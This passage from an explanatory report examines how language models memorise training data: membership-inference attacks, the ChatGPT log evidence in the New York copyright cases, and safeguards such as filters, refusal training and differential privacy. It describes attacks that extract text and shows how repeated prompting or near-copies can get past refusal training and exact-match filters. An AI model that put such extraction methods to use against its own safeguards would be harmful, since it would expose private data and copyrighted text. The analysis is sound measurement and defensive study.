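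The attack worked, but not very well. A common score for such attacks is how often they rank a training record above a new one, and guessing would give 50%. Under realistic training conditions, the attack scored below 70% for every size of model. Repetition made the attack stronger. The score rose from 62% to 74% when the researchers trained a model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it.

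Some earlier studies reported scores of about 80% with simpler attacks. Many of these studies used documents written after the model's training as the records it had not seen. An attack can do well on such a test by recognising the style or subjects of a particular year, without detecting memorisation. When researchers removed this clue, the simpler attacks often did little better than guessing.

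Results for individual records were unstable. For many of them, the attack was correct about half the time, and a record that seemed exposed could seem safe after the researchers retrained the model with the data in a different order.

Membership inference was also a poor guide to extraction. Of the 1,000 records that the attack ranked most likely to be training data, 713 were, compared with about 500 expected by chance. But even the easiest of these to extract had only about a 1-in-100,000 chance of appearing when the researchers supplied its first 50 tokens, so an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting it. Larger models memorise more, so the link might be stronger for them, but a tester can't assume that a record is extractable just because an attacker can tell it was in the training data.

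More recently, *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA was much less reliable against well-trained models and when only a small share of the candidate records had been in the training data. For example, if an attack finds 4% of training records and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, most of the records it flags will be wrong when fewer than about 2.4% of the candidates were in the training data.

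| Candidates that were in the training data | Correct accusations per million candidates | False accusations per million candidates | Share that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20,000 | 500 | 98% |
| 1% | 400 | 990 | 29% |

Researchers usually test with an equal mix, as in the top row. A stranger checking a long list of names against a clinic's model would have a mix closer to the bottom row's, and most of the matches they claimed would be wrong.

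The same study found that the set of records flagged as most vulnerable changed considerably from one run to the next. The overall ranking was more stable, so the study recommends using LiRA to rank records by risk instead of relying on one run to identify the exposed ones.

If a tester measures a million records and reports the highest result as the worst case, that result may be due to chance. A sensible tester would measure the highest-ranked records again on a newly trained model, or plant records designed to be easy to memorise and measure those. Not knowing which person is most exposed doesn't justify going back to the average, because somebody may still be at high risk.

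### What developers publish

Developers' reports have mostly given averages. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report for a family of open-weight models, is one example. It used the same kind of yes-or-no test as the 2024 reports for Google's Gemini 1.5 and Meta's Llama 3.

Gemma 2's developers ran the usual 50-token test on a uniform sample of the training data. The models reproduced less than 0.1% of the passages exactly, a lower rate than that of earlier models of similar size. The rate was somewhat higher when the developers allowed differences of up to 10%. The rate was also higher for code, wiki pages and scientific sources than for other text.

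The books study, an outside test, gave a similar result. The 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 completed about 0.10% of the Books3 passages. This agreement supports a low average rate, but neither figure would help an author whose book was memorised much more than average.

A memorisation rate below 0.1% can also amount to a lot of text. The largest Gemma 2 model was trained on 13 trillion tokens, or 130 billion passages of 100 tokens each. If the model could complete 0.1% of them, that would be 130 million passages. The true number is lower, because 0.1% is an upper limit and many passages are probably duplicates.

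Google DeepMind also used an automated tool to search the memorised outputs for personal data, such as phone numbers and account numbers, and sort it by severity. The tool found nothing in the most severe category, and less severe personal information in 0.00026% of the memorised data. The developers say this figure is probably an overestimate, because the tool ignores context and sometimes flags harmless text.

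The check also covered only outputs that already counted as memorised, so it would miss a phone number that the model reproduced correctly if the model changed too many of the words around it. A random sample of the training data is unlikely to include the few people at greatest risk. The developers don't report how many passages they tested, so readers can't judge how reassuring it is that they found nothing severe. Planting made-up phone numbers in the training data, as Google had done years earlier for Smart Compose, would have given a much better idea of the risk to a real number.

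## Worked example: the ChatGPT logs in the New York copyright cases

Twenty million ChatGPT conversations are evidence in *In re OpenAI*, the group of copyright cases before Judge Stein in New York. They support OpenAI's claim that few people received copied text in ordinary use, but they are much weaker evidence about any particular article or book. The same rate of copying would be alarming if the text came from medical records.

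A group of news publishers is suing over 10.8 million works, and a group of authors is suing over 212 books. The publishers are the *New York Times*, the Daily News group, Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting (CIR) and The Intercept. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that the publishers, OpenAI and Microsoft put their arguments to the judge on 4 September, ahead of a possible trial.

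According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), the 20 million conversations are a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample excludes conversations from business customers and developers who use the models through OpenAI's API. The models at issue run from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, so the results don't apply to current models.

### The measurements

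The figures below come from OpenAI's brief against the publishers, *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), and its brief against the authors, so the plaintiffs' results are given as OpenAI reports them.

| Test | Who ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search for news works in 20 million logs | OpenAI's expert | 24 verbatim matches |
| Searches for each publisher's own works in the logs | Publishers' experts | 0.02 to 1.1 matches per million |
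| Prompts about 710 random news works | OpenAI's expert | No matches in over 68,000 outputs |
| Over 9,400 adversarial prompts about 19 news works | OpenAI's expert | 2.3% of the content on average |
| Over 250 million prompts designed to force matches | Experts for the *Times*, Daily News and Ziff Davis | Partial matches for under 2.6% of works, averaging under 4.4% of each |
| Search for 212 books in the same 20 million logs | OpenAI's expert | 14 verbatim or near-verbatim matches |
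| Search for the books in 108 million logs | Authors | 31 matches |
| Over 5.3 million prompts, mostly passages from the books | Authors' expert | At most 1,899 words in a row |

The publishers have not yet asked for judgment against OpenAI over its outputs. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* explains that the publishers want the court to rule first on their request for sanctions over missing logs.

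### What 24 in 20 million means

Twenty-four matches in 20 million conversations is 1.2 per million. Another random sample of the same size would probably give a slightly different count. For rare, independent events, the typical variation is about the square root of the count, so a rough 95% interval for the rate is

$$\frac{24 \pm 1.96\sqrt{24}}{20\text{ million}} \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.7 \text{ per million}.$$

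An exact calculation gives about 0.8 to 1.8 matches per million conversations. A billion conversations would then contain about 1,200 matches, probably between 770 and 1,790.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles the exchange of evidence in the case, put the total number of ChatGPT logs in the tens of billions. At the same rate, ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 matches, which is a lot of copying in total but only about one match for every 900 of the publishers' works. The longest news matches that OpenAI lists are 29 and 43 words. Hardly anyone would cancel a subscription because of them, so the logs are good evidence for OpenAI on whether verbatim copying has hurt the publishers' market.

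It is not a defence to every claim. OpenAI accepts in a footnote that a particular output needs its own infringement analysis if the publishers say it is too similar to an article.

The interval also accounts only for random sampling error, not for matches the search missed or conversations that could not have been sampled.

According to PPC Land, the parties' experts identified 68 alleged matches in 108 million conversations in their opening reports, and OpenAI's expert concluded that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of the 68. That conclusion helps OpenAI against a separate claim that it concealed infringement by removing copyright notices. It helps less on market harm, because a user who knows that a passage comes from the *Times* may have asked for it instead of visiting the site.

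### What zero in 68,000 means

OpenAI's expert found no matches when prompting the models about 710 randomly chosen works. This does not mean that the true rate is zero. If each output has a chance $p$ of containing a match, the chance of seeing none in $n$ outputs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n} = \frac{3}{68{,}000} \approx 44 \text{ per million}.$$

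Statisticians call this the **rule of three**. The limit is about 37 times the rate in the logs. A model that produced matches at the log rate would have had a 92% chance of producing none in this test.

Even 44 per million may be too low an upper limit, because the expert collected about 96 outputs for each work, so the outputs were not independent. If a model has memorised a few works heavily and the rest hardly at all, as Cooper and colleagues found with books, asking about the same work again adds little information about the others. The useful sample size is then 710 works, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.42% of works. At that rate, the model could readily reproduce up to about 46,000 of 10.8 million works when asked.

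The test is even weaker for any single work. If 96 outputs contain no match, the chance of a match is probably below about 3% per output, but someone who wanted the article could ask 200 times and might still get a match.

### Logs, outputs and books

OpenAI's brief against the authors describes 14 matches in "95 million outputs from the 20 million ChatGPT conversation logs" and gives a rate of 0.00007%, which is the number of matches divided by the number of conversations. Conversations average 4.75 outputs each, so dividing by outputs gives a lower rate of about 0.000015%.

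| Matches | Divided by | Rate per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (OpenAI's expert) | 20 million conversations | 0.70 | 0.38 to 1.17 |
| 14 (OpenAI's expert) | 95 million outputs | 0.15 | 0.08 to 0.25 |
| 31 (authors) | 108 million conversations | 0.29 | 0.20 to 0.41 |

OpenAI used the denominator that is less favourable to itself. Conversations are better for estimating how often users received copied text, while outputs are better for comparing ChatGPT with a laboratory test that counts single replies. Comparing the 0.15 in the second row with the 0.29 in the third would suggest that the authors found twice OpenAI's rate, but per conversation they found less than half of it.

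The same problem affects the publishers' rates. The lowest, for *The Intercept*, is 0.000002%. That would be less than half a match in 20 million conversations, so the expert must have searched more conversations or divided by the number of outputs instead of conversations. The rate is also low partly because *The Intercept* has published far fewer articles than the *Times*, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT is less likely to reproduce an *Intercept* article when someone asks for one.

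An author cannot use any of these denominators to learn about a particular book. Fourteen matches could involve up to 14 of the 212 books, or 6.6% of them, which sounds very different from 0.7 per million.

Twelve of the 14 matches were 32 words or fewer, and the other two were 67 and 122 words. OpenAI adds that none was more than 0.017% of a book. That is hard to reconcile with the longest match, because a book would need more than 700,000 words for 122 words to be 0.017% of it. *A Game of Thrones*, one of the longer novels in the case, has about 300,000. Perhaps the match came from a collected edition, or OpenAI counted only some of the words. Either way, 122 words is a tiny part of a novel, but a court should ask for the calculation.

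### The results under attack

An average of 2.3% across 19 articles could mean that the models reproduced a little of each one, or 44% of one and none of the other 18. The expert took one work from each of 19 outlets, so a single article represented the six million that the *Times* asserts.

The publishers' experts used far more prompts, non-public versions of GPT, and settings that ordinary ChatGPT users cannot access. OpenAI stresses that even these tests produced partial matches for fewer than 2.6% of the works. Applied to the *Times*'s articles, 2.6% would be about 157,000, though the true number may be much lower because 2.6% is an upper limit across three publishers.

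The publishers' study was larger, but it may not have been the stronger attack. If the 2.6% is a share of all the works those publishers assert, their experts recovered at most about 0.1% of the content on average (2.6% of works, multiplied by 4.4% of each). OpenAI's expert recovered about 20 times that share from the 19 articles. One likely reason is that OpenAI's expert used nearly 500 prompts per article, while the publishers' 250 million prompts would come to about 40 per article even if spread over the *Times*'s articles alone. The two sides may also have counted matches differently.

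OpenAI compares the 4.4% with *Authors Guild v. Google*, in which researchers recovered up to 16% of a book from Google's snippets and the court still found the use fair. This compares an average with a maximum. A like-for-like comparison would use the largest share of any one article that the publishers' experts recovered.

For books, the authors' expert mostly gave the models passages from the novels and asked them to continue word for word. The longest result was 1,899 consecutive words of *A Game of Thrones*, or 0.62% of the book. That is about 38 times the 50 words that were the most either expert could get in *Kadrey*. Because even prompts designed to extract text produced so little in that case, Judge Chhabria could infer that ordinary users would get nothing that mattered. Judge Stein can't draw the same inference here. Still, most people who could supply the passages for such prompts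 would already have the book.

The result also shows that at least one model had memorised that part of the novel, even though the experts found no match longer than 122 words in the 20 million logs.

### Microsoft's Copilot counts

Microsoft searched a different set of conversations, 8.2 million from its Copilot chatbot. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*, reports three counts from Microsoft's filings.

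| Works | What counted | Copilot logs or responses | Per million logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | At least 30 matching words | 24 | 2.9 |
| News content | At least 16 words in common | 59,545 | 7,260 |
| CIR's reporting | "Substantial overlap", in Microsoft's words | 51 | 6.2 |

The news count is almost 2,500 times the book count, but the two counts cover different works, and a 16-word threshold is much easier to meet than a 30-word one. The news count also covers articles that Copilot had fetched from the web to write its answers, so it does not measure memorisation.

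The sample is also unusual because, according to Microsoft, it consists of conversations that mentioned the publishers' websites, which made matches with their articles more likely. Microsoft argues that this makes the low counts even more favourable to it. The argument is reasonable for news, although 59,545 logs is 0.7% of the sample and not obviously a low count. It is weaker for books, because people who mention a newspaper's website aren't especially likely to ask for a chapter of a book.

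None of these rates can be extrapolated to Copilot's total use, because the sample was not meant to represent it. The per-work result is more informative. Only 10 of the 212 books produced a match.

### Missing logs and the sanctions motion

The publishers argue that nobody should rely on the ChatGPT sample either. In a motion of 9 July, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to bar OpenAI from using the sample for any purpose, to find that the logs contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" copying of their work, to instruct the jury accordingly, and to award them their costs. They make three complaints about the sample itself.

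The publishers say that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the *Times* sued, and kept deleting them after Judge Wang ordered it to stop in May 2025. Many were conversations that users had chosen to delete or not to save, and those users may not be typical. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Judge Stein thought it a "permissible inference" that some people delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

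The publishers also object to substitutions in the sample of 20 million conversations. They had chosen the conversations from a list, but OpenAI replaced over a million that it had since deleted and another 731,402 because of a processing error. In their motion, the publishers say that these changes affected 10% of the sample and left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages. A shortage of such conversations could hide infringing outputs, but it would not bias an estimate of memorisation in the same way.

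OpenAI's first version of the sample contained 19 billion redactions, more than a thousand per log, and Judge Wang called it "unusable". OpenAI produced a less redacted version in January 2026, but the publishers say that many redactions remain, including of their own names and web addresses. Redactions can hide a match by splitting it. For example, blacking out a name in the middle of a 40-word passage leaves two runs of about 20 words, and a search for 30-word matches would miss both.

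In the motion, the publishers also accuse OpenAI of misleading the court. They allege that when OpenAI said it could not readily search its logs, it already had 78 million conversations with identifying details removed, as well as tools to search them.

OpenAI replied on 14 August that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine practice in heavily litigated cases, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). In March, Judge Wang had ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more logs but put off deciding an earlier request for sanctions, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. The July motion was still pending in September. In October, OpenAI repeated the figure of 24 in 20 million when it opposed the publishers' request for summary judgment,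 according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

A simple calculation shows how much the missing conversations could matter. Let $r$ be the observed rate, $m$ the share of all conversations that are missing, and $k$ how many times likelier a missing conversation was to contain a match. The true rate is then

$$r \times (1 - m + mk).$$

With $r$ at 1.2 per million, this gives the following results.

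| Share missing | Missing conversations 10 times likelier to match | 100 times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 per million | 13 per million |
| 30% | 4.4 per million | 37 per million |

The shares and multiples are illustrative, because the public version of the motion blacks out how much OpenAI deleted. Even in the worst case shown, only one conversation in 27,000 contains a match, so missing logs alone are unlikely to mean that matches are common. They could still make the estimated number of copies 30 times too low, so OpenAI's interval of 0.8 to 1.8 per million is much too narrow for all ChatGPT conversations.

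### If the 24 matches were medical records

Suppose each of the 24 matches were a passage from a real patient's medical record, and all the other results were the same.

| Evidence | News articles | Medical records |
|---|---|---|
| 24 matches in 20 million logs | Too few to replace a newspaper | Up to 24 patients whose details reached a user |
| Longest news match of 43 words | A small part of most articles | Long enough for a name, a diagnosis and a treatment |
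| No matches for 710 works | Simple requests rarely produce an article | Up to 0.4% of patients could still be exposed |
| 2.3% of the content under attack | Less than most readers would want | The 2.3% may include the diagnosis |
| Source obvious in 63 of 68 alleged matches | Little sign that ChatGPT hid the source | The user knows whose record it is |

Twelve thousand short quotations from old newspapers in ten billion conversations would do the publishers little harm, but the same rate of 1.2 per million would be a scandal if the text came from medical records. OpenAI would want to find every disclosure, and under EU law it might have to notify the regulator and the patients.

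OpenAI's argument about the age of the articles would also fail under a privacy standard. OpenAI says that two-thirds of the *Times*'s works date from before 1981 and that ChatGPT can't harm demand for today's news by repeating them. But a living patient could still lose a job or a relationship over a leaked psychiatric record from 1980.

The attacks would also deserve more weight in a case about medical records. A judge considering market harm can discount an attack that took 250 million prompts, because no reader would go to that trouble for an article. A European regulator would ask whether anyone was reasonably likely to use such an attack to get medical records. Blackmailers might, if the prompts were cheap, and someone looking for one patient would need far fewer prompts than a team testing millions of works. The regulator would then want the result for the most exposed patient, which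 an average over 19 people does not show.

The deleted conversations would still bias the count in the same way, and in the United States a patient whose record reached only one user might still lose a claim for public disclosure of private facts.

The sample would also be a poor place to look for leaks, because OpenAI removed names, contact details and numeric identifiers before handing it over. If ChatGPT had given out a woman's phone number a thousand times, the publishers' experts would find a thousand redactions. Only someone with the original logs could check for such a leak.

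### Users' conversations as evidence

To let the publishers check how often ChatGPT copied their articles, OpenAI had to give them millions of conversations that had nothing to do with the case, which it fought for months. In its objection of 10 December, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that people use ChatGPT to write intimate letters, ask about their immigration status and manage their money. OpenAI's process for removing identifying details was not designed to remove this kind of private information, including medical details.

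OpenAI proposed a narrower method, in which the parties would search the sample for agreed terms and strings of matching words, and OpenAI would hand over only the conversations the search found. Automatic classifiers would describe the rest without anyone reading them. The publishers had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant to their works, or 200 to 1,200 in a sample of 20 million.

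The publishers called the concern for users a pretext. In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and in December refused to reconsider. The judge held that conversations containing text copied from the publishers' articles were relevant to their claims, and that the others were relevant to OpenAI's defence, which relies partly on people's other uses of ChatGPT.

Judge Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had relied on a case in which an appeals court protected thousands of wiretapped phone calls. According to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI must produce millions of user conversation logs in discovery*, the judge answered that ChatGPT's users had a weaker privacy interest than people whose calls were secretly recorded, because they had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily. The judge also relied on three safeguards. The sample was a small part of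 the total, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited who could see the logs. The publishers' sanctions motion also quotes the ruling's point that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome method.

The argument from relevance is strong. OpenAI wanted to use the 20 million conversations as the denominator for its rate while withholding nearly all of them from the publishers. A search controlled by OpenAI would also have found only the kinds of copying that the agreed terms could catch. Experts for the *Times* and the Daily News group eventually found 1.1 matches per million, almost the same as OpenAI's 1.2. The narrower method might therefore have given a similar answer, but the publishers could not have known that without an independent search.

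The argument that users shared their conversations voluntarily is weaker. Users shared them with a chatbot to get help, and few can have expected a newspaper's lawyers to read them. Under the theory of contextual integrity, that change of audience makes the disclosure a privacy problem.

The risk to users also has to be judged by the worst case. In its objection, OpenAI points out that AOL released the searches of 650,000 people without their names in 2006, and two *Times* reporters identified one of them. One person in 650,000 is about 1.5 per million, close to the rate at which ChatGPT reproduced the publishers' articles. If the same share of the 20 million conversations could be traced, about 30 could be linked to a real user. But AOL had put its data online for anyone to study, whereas the protective order restricts the ChatGPT logs to people working on the case.

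## Judging safeguards and formal guarantees

Most safeguards against memorisation reduce how often a model reproduces its training data, without limiting the risk to any particular record. That can be enough to support a fair use defence, which depends partly on how much text reaches readers, but it doesn't help a person whose address the safeguard misses. Differential privacy does limit the risk to every record, but the limit can be very loose for someone who appears in many records.

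### Deduplication, refusal training and filters

In its brief against the New York authors, OpenAI describes four kinds of safeguard for the models in that case.

| Safeguard | What it does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Removes repeated passages from the training data | Text that the model memorises from a single copy |
| Training adjustments | Use all the data before repeating any, and discourage the model from learning the quirks of single examples | Unusual examples that the model learns anyway |
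| Refusal training | Teaches the model to refuse requests for copyrighted text | Passages that nobody asked for |
| Output filter | Checks replies against a list of sequences | Sequences that are not on the list |

OpenAI says it was already deduplicating its data for GPT-2 in 2019. For GPT-3 it also looked for near-matches, and for later models it looked for repeated phrases, such as passages that many book reviews quote. Because repetition makes memorisation much more likely, this should help most with famous works. But GPT-2 still gave out private contact details, and Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) point out in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* that deduplication doesn't guarantee that a model won't memorise an example that appears only once.

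According to OpenAI, its internal evaluations found refusal training "enormously successful", but the brief gives no success rate. Even with a very high rate, a persistent user could still obtain a protected text. Suppose a model refuses 99.9% of requests for a song's lyrics, and each reply is independent. A thousand users who each ask once would receive about one copy between them, which hardly affects the market, but one person who asks a thousand times has a 63% chance of getting the lyrics. OpenAI also aimed this training at copyrighted text, so its success doesn't show how the models respond to requests for a stranger's address.

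The output filter is a **Bloom filter**, a compact way of storing a list that software can check quickly. It always recognises a listed sequence, but occasionally flags one that isn't listed. OpenAI considers it infeasible to check every reply against all its training data, so it ran tests to find the sequences its models were most likely to reproduce, and listed only those. This is a sensible way to lower the rate of copying, because a small number of passages may account for most of it. But the filter protects a person only if the tests found that person's data.

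A longer list may be more practical than OpenAI suggests. For a public dataset of about 800 gigabytes, Ippolito and colleagues needed 1.6 gigabytes to list the 10-token sequences that occurred often, and would have needed 40.5 gigabytes to list every 10-token sequence. At the same ratio, a full list for ten trillion words of text (roughly 60 terabytes) would need about 3 terabytes. Checking a list that long for every user would take a lot of computation and block many harmless phrases, but it doesn't look impossible.

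OpenAI cites the 14 matches in 20 million conversations as evidence that its safeguards work. The logs can't show how much the safeguards contributed, since nobody has reported how often the same models would have copied text without them. Running the same prompts with each safeguard switched off in turn would measure its contribution, but testing deduplication this way would require training another model without it.

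In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and masks personal data in text. A developer could run such a tool on training data or a chatbot's replies without a list of known addresses. It would lower the rate of leaks but couldn't guarantee that none occur. If it found 99% of the ten million addresses in a training set, 100,000 would remain, and the developer wouldn't know which ones.

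### What an exact-match filter lets through

Ippolito and colleagues tested what a perfect filter for exact matches would achieve. They used GPT-Neo models, whose training data is public, and listed every 10-token sequence that occurred in the data at least ten times. Whenever the next token would have completed a listed sequence, the filter made the model choose a different token, so the model could never output a listed sequence.

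In a prefix-suffix test, the filter made the outputs much less similar to the source, even for heavily repeated passages. A reader would still recognise some outputs as copies, many of them lists of numbers. GitHub's filter for Copilot had the same weakness, which the researchers reported to GitHub and OpenAI before submitting their paper.

These models and filters are now old, but any filter that blocks only exact matches has the same weakness. A developer can't detect it with an exact-match test, because the filter already blocks the outputs that the test would count.

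### Differential privacy

**Differential privacy** limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let $A$ be a training method that involves some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ by one record. The method is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every event $E$,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in E] + \delta.$$

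In differential privacy, epsilon ($\varepsilon$) limits how many times likelier a woman's record can make any event that depends on the trained model, such as someone using the model to guess her account number. Delta ($\delta$) is a small extra allowance. Smaller values of both give stronger protection. Developers usually achieve this guarantee by limiting how far each training example can change the weights in one step, then adding random noise to mask its remaining effect.

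Suppose a customer's record contains a random ten-digit account number. Someone using a model trained without her record has a 1-in-10-billion chance of guessing it. Under differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 2$, including the record can multiply that chance by at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$, so the new chance is at most 7.4 in 10 billion, plus $\delta$. This limit holds however many prompts the person tries before guessing, because it covers the whole model. It also holds for the most unusual person in the data, whose leaked record an average rate could hide.

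The limit is much weaker if the record appears more than once. With ten copies, removing her data means changing ten records, and each change can multiply the chance by up to $e^2$. Together, they can multiply it by up to $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, which raises the upper limit to about 5%, plus a larger allowance for $\delta$. The real chance may be far lower, but the guarantee no longer rules out a serious risk.

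Protection is also weaker for facts with few possible values. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a man's record was in an HIV clinic's training data. With $\varepsilon = 2$, the attacker could be right up to $e^2/(1+e^2)$, or 88%, of the time. With the same epsilon, an account number can be almost impossible to guess because it has so many possible values.

### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, an open-weight model with one billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) described it as the most capable model yet trained from scratch with differential privacy. The technical report of the same name (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 in 10 billion.

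The guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. Google packed short documents into shared sequences and split long ones across several. Google could also sample the same document up to seven times, although for most sources it did so fewer than three times. The guarantee treats each repeated sequence as a separate record. Applying VaultGemma's epsilon and delta to the ten-digit number gives these limits.

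| Sequences containing the number | Upper limit on the chance of guessing it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 in 10 billion |
| 2 | 64 in 10 billion |
| 7 | 1 in 7,100 |
| 10 | 5.7% |
| 12 or more | No useful limit |

Google's own sampling could put a document in the seventh-copy row. A number that appears on a dozen web pages would be in the bottom row even if Google sampled each page only once. Google filtered out certain personal information before training, which should reduce the actual risk but doesn't change the formula.

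The web page for Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* advertises that the model "helps ensure privacy compliance", and it may well help. But EU regulators ask about the risk to each person, so a developer relying on the model's privacy guarantee would need to know how many training sequences mention the most exposed person.

The guarantee also depends on delta. The training set's 13 trillion tokens would fill about 12.7 billion sequences. A method that published each sequence in full with a probability of 1.1 in 10 billion would satisfy the definition, but would leak 1.4 sequences on average. VaultGemma's random noise doesn't fail in this all-or-nothing way, so the example shows a weakness in the guarantee that epsilon and delta define and doesn't predict how the model will behave.

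Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues also ran the usual 50-token test on about a million training samples. They found no exact matches and none that differed by 10% or less, whereas every earlier Gemma model had memorised a detectable amount.

By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per million, which would be 390,000 passages of 100 tokens across the whole training set. The formal guarantee is therefore stronger evidence about text that appears only once. VaultGemma is also worse at predicting text in general, which may explain part of the difference from the other models.

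That loss of quality is large. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

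According to the technical report, models trained with differential privacy lag roughly five years behind those trained without it. The gap is widest for trivia, probably because doing well requires learning many specific facts. Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any one record, whether the record contains a private address or the capital of a small country.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) that private training also makes models generate more false claims. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and prompted it to write new ones. Software then split each generated article into claims and checked them against Wikipedia.

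On AI topics that were mostly new to the model, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning. With differentially private fine-tuning, the figure fell to 33.8% at an epsilon of 16 and 31.6% at an epsilon of 8. The model had scored 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so it seems to have learned almost nothing about these topics at the stricter setting. The drop at an epsilon of 16 was not statistically significant when the researchers averaged by topic, but human reviewers also found more unsupported claims. The private models made things up instead of leaving out what they had not learned. This matters for privacy because a false statement about a patient can do as much harm as a true one.

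A privately trained model learned facts only if they appeared several times, which is the same effect as in the table of copies. The training method can't separate useful facts from secrets if many pages repeat them.

In September 2026, Ramesh and colleagues still chose VaultGemma as the privately pretrained model to test. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's engineers have since worked on private fine-tuning, including tools to audit and deploy the resulting models. Private fine-tuning is cheaper than private pretraining and suits a hospital that wants to train an existing model on its own records. But it protects only the records used at that stage, and the model may already have memorised personal data from its original training.

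### Near access-freeness

**Near access-freeness** is a similar guarantee for copyright. In the United States, a plaintiff must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the alleged copy is substantially similar to it. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turn this into a comparison with a "safe" model that had no access to the work. In the strictest version, a model $p$ is $k$-near access-free if, for every prompt $x$, every output $y$ and every protected work $C$,

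$$p(y \mid x) \le 2^{k} \times \text{safe}_C(y \mid x).$$

Here $k$ is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the limit on how much more likely the output can be. The same limit applies to a whole set of outputs, such as everything substantially similar to $C$. Whether a few bits matter depends on how likely the output was to begin with.

| Output | Chance under the safe model | Limit with 1 bit | Limit with 10 bits |
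|---|---|---|---|
| A distinctive 50-token passage | 1 in a quadrillion | 2 in a quadrillion | About 1 in a trillion |
| A diagnosis from 1,000 equally likely ones | 0.1% | 0.2% | No useful limit |
| A yes-or-no diagnosis | 50% | No useful limit | No useful limit |

Ten bits are harmless for the passage, because the probability of reproducing it is so small that it stays close to zero even when multiplied by a thousand, but a single bit can reveal the yes-or-no diagnosis. Vyas and colleagues make the same point about the law, noting that leaking a few bits about a person can seriously violate their privacy, while copyright protects only works with a minimum amount of original expression.

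Near access-freeness covers only a model's outputs, not its weights. A model could store its entire training set and still satisfy the definition, provided it never output anything too similar to that data. Satisfying the definition would therefore be no defence to a claim like GEMA's in Munich, where the court found that the weights contained copies.

To build such a model, the developer divides the training data in two so that each work is in only one half, then trains a model on each half, so at least one model has never seen any given work. The combined model gives each possible output the lower of the two models' probabilities, then scales these probabilities up so that they total 100%. A passage that only one model has memorised will normally become very unlikely. This depends on thorough deduplication, because a copy in each half would let both models memorise the same text.

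### Where near access-freeness fails

In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2026) proves that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still reproduce its training data word for word. One problem can arise in the scaling step when a prompt describes only the ideas of a book, which copyright does not protect, and one of the two models has memorised a passage from that book.

| Memorising model's chance of the passage | Other model's chance | Combined model's chance |
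|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in a quadrillion | About 1 in 100 trillion |
| 100% | 1 in a quadrillion | 100% |

In the top row, both models give some probability to other outputs, which take up nearly all the probability after scaling. The figure assumes that the other model gives each of those outputs at least as much probability as the memorising model does. In the bottom row, the memorising model gives every other output a probability of zero, so scaling raises the passage's probability to 100%. The method's theorem still holds, because it allows $k$ to vary with the prompt. For this prompt $k$ is about 50 bits, so the guarantee offers no protection.

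The other problem arises even if $k$ is fixed and small, because the limit applies to each prompt separately. At one bit per reply, a user could in principle recover a 300-character passage (2,400 bits) from 2,400 replies. Cohen proves that some near access-free models allow a user to reconstruct the whole dataset in this way. Differential privacy avoids the problem because its limit covers everything a user can learn from the model.

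Both proofs use training methods that Cohen designed to fail. They show that the definition can't guarantee protection, but they don't show that ordinary models leak like this. Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many practical settings.

There is also a legal objection, which Cohen attributes to Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann. A defendant who copied a work can't escape liability by showing that it would otherwise have copied the same text from somewhere else. A comparison with a safe model may therefore be irrelevant to liability.

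### Can copyright be reduced to privacy?

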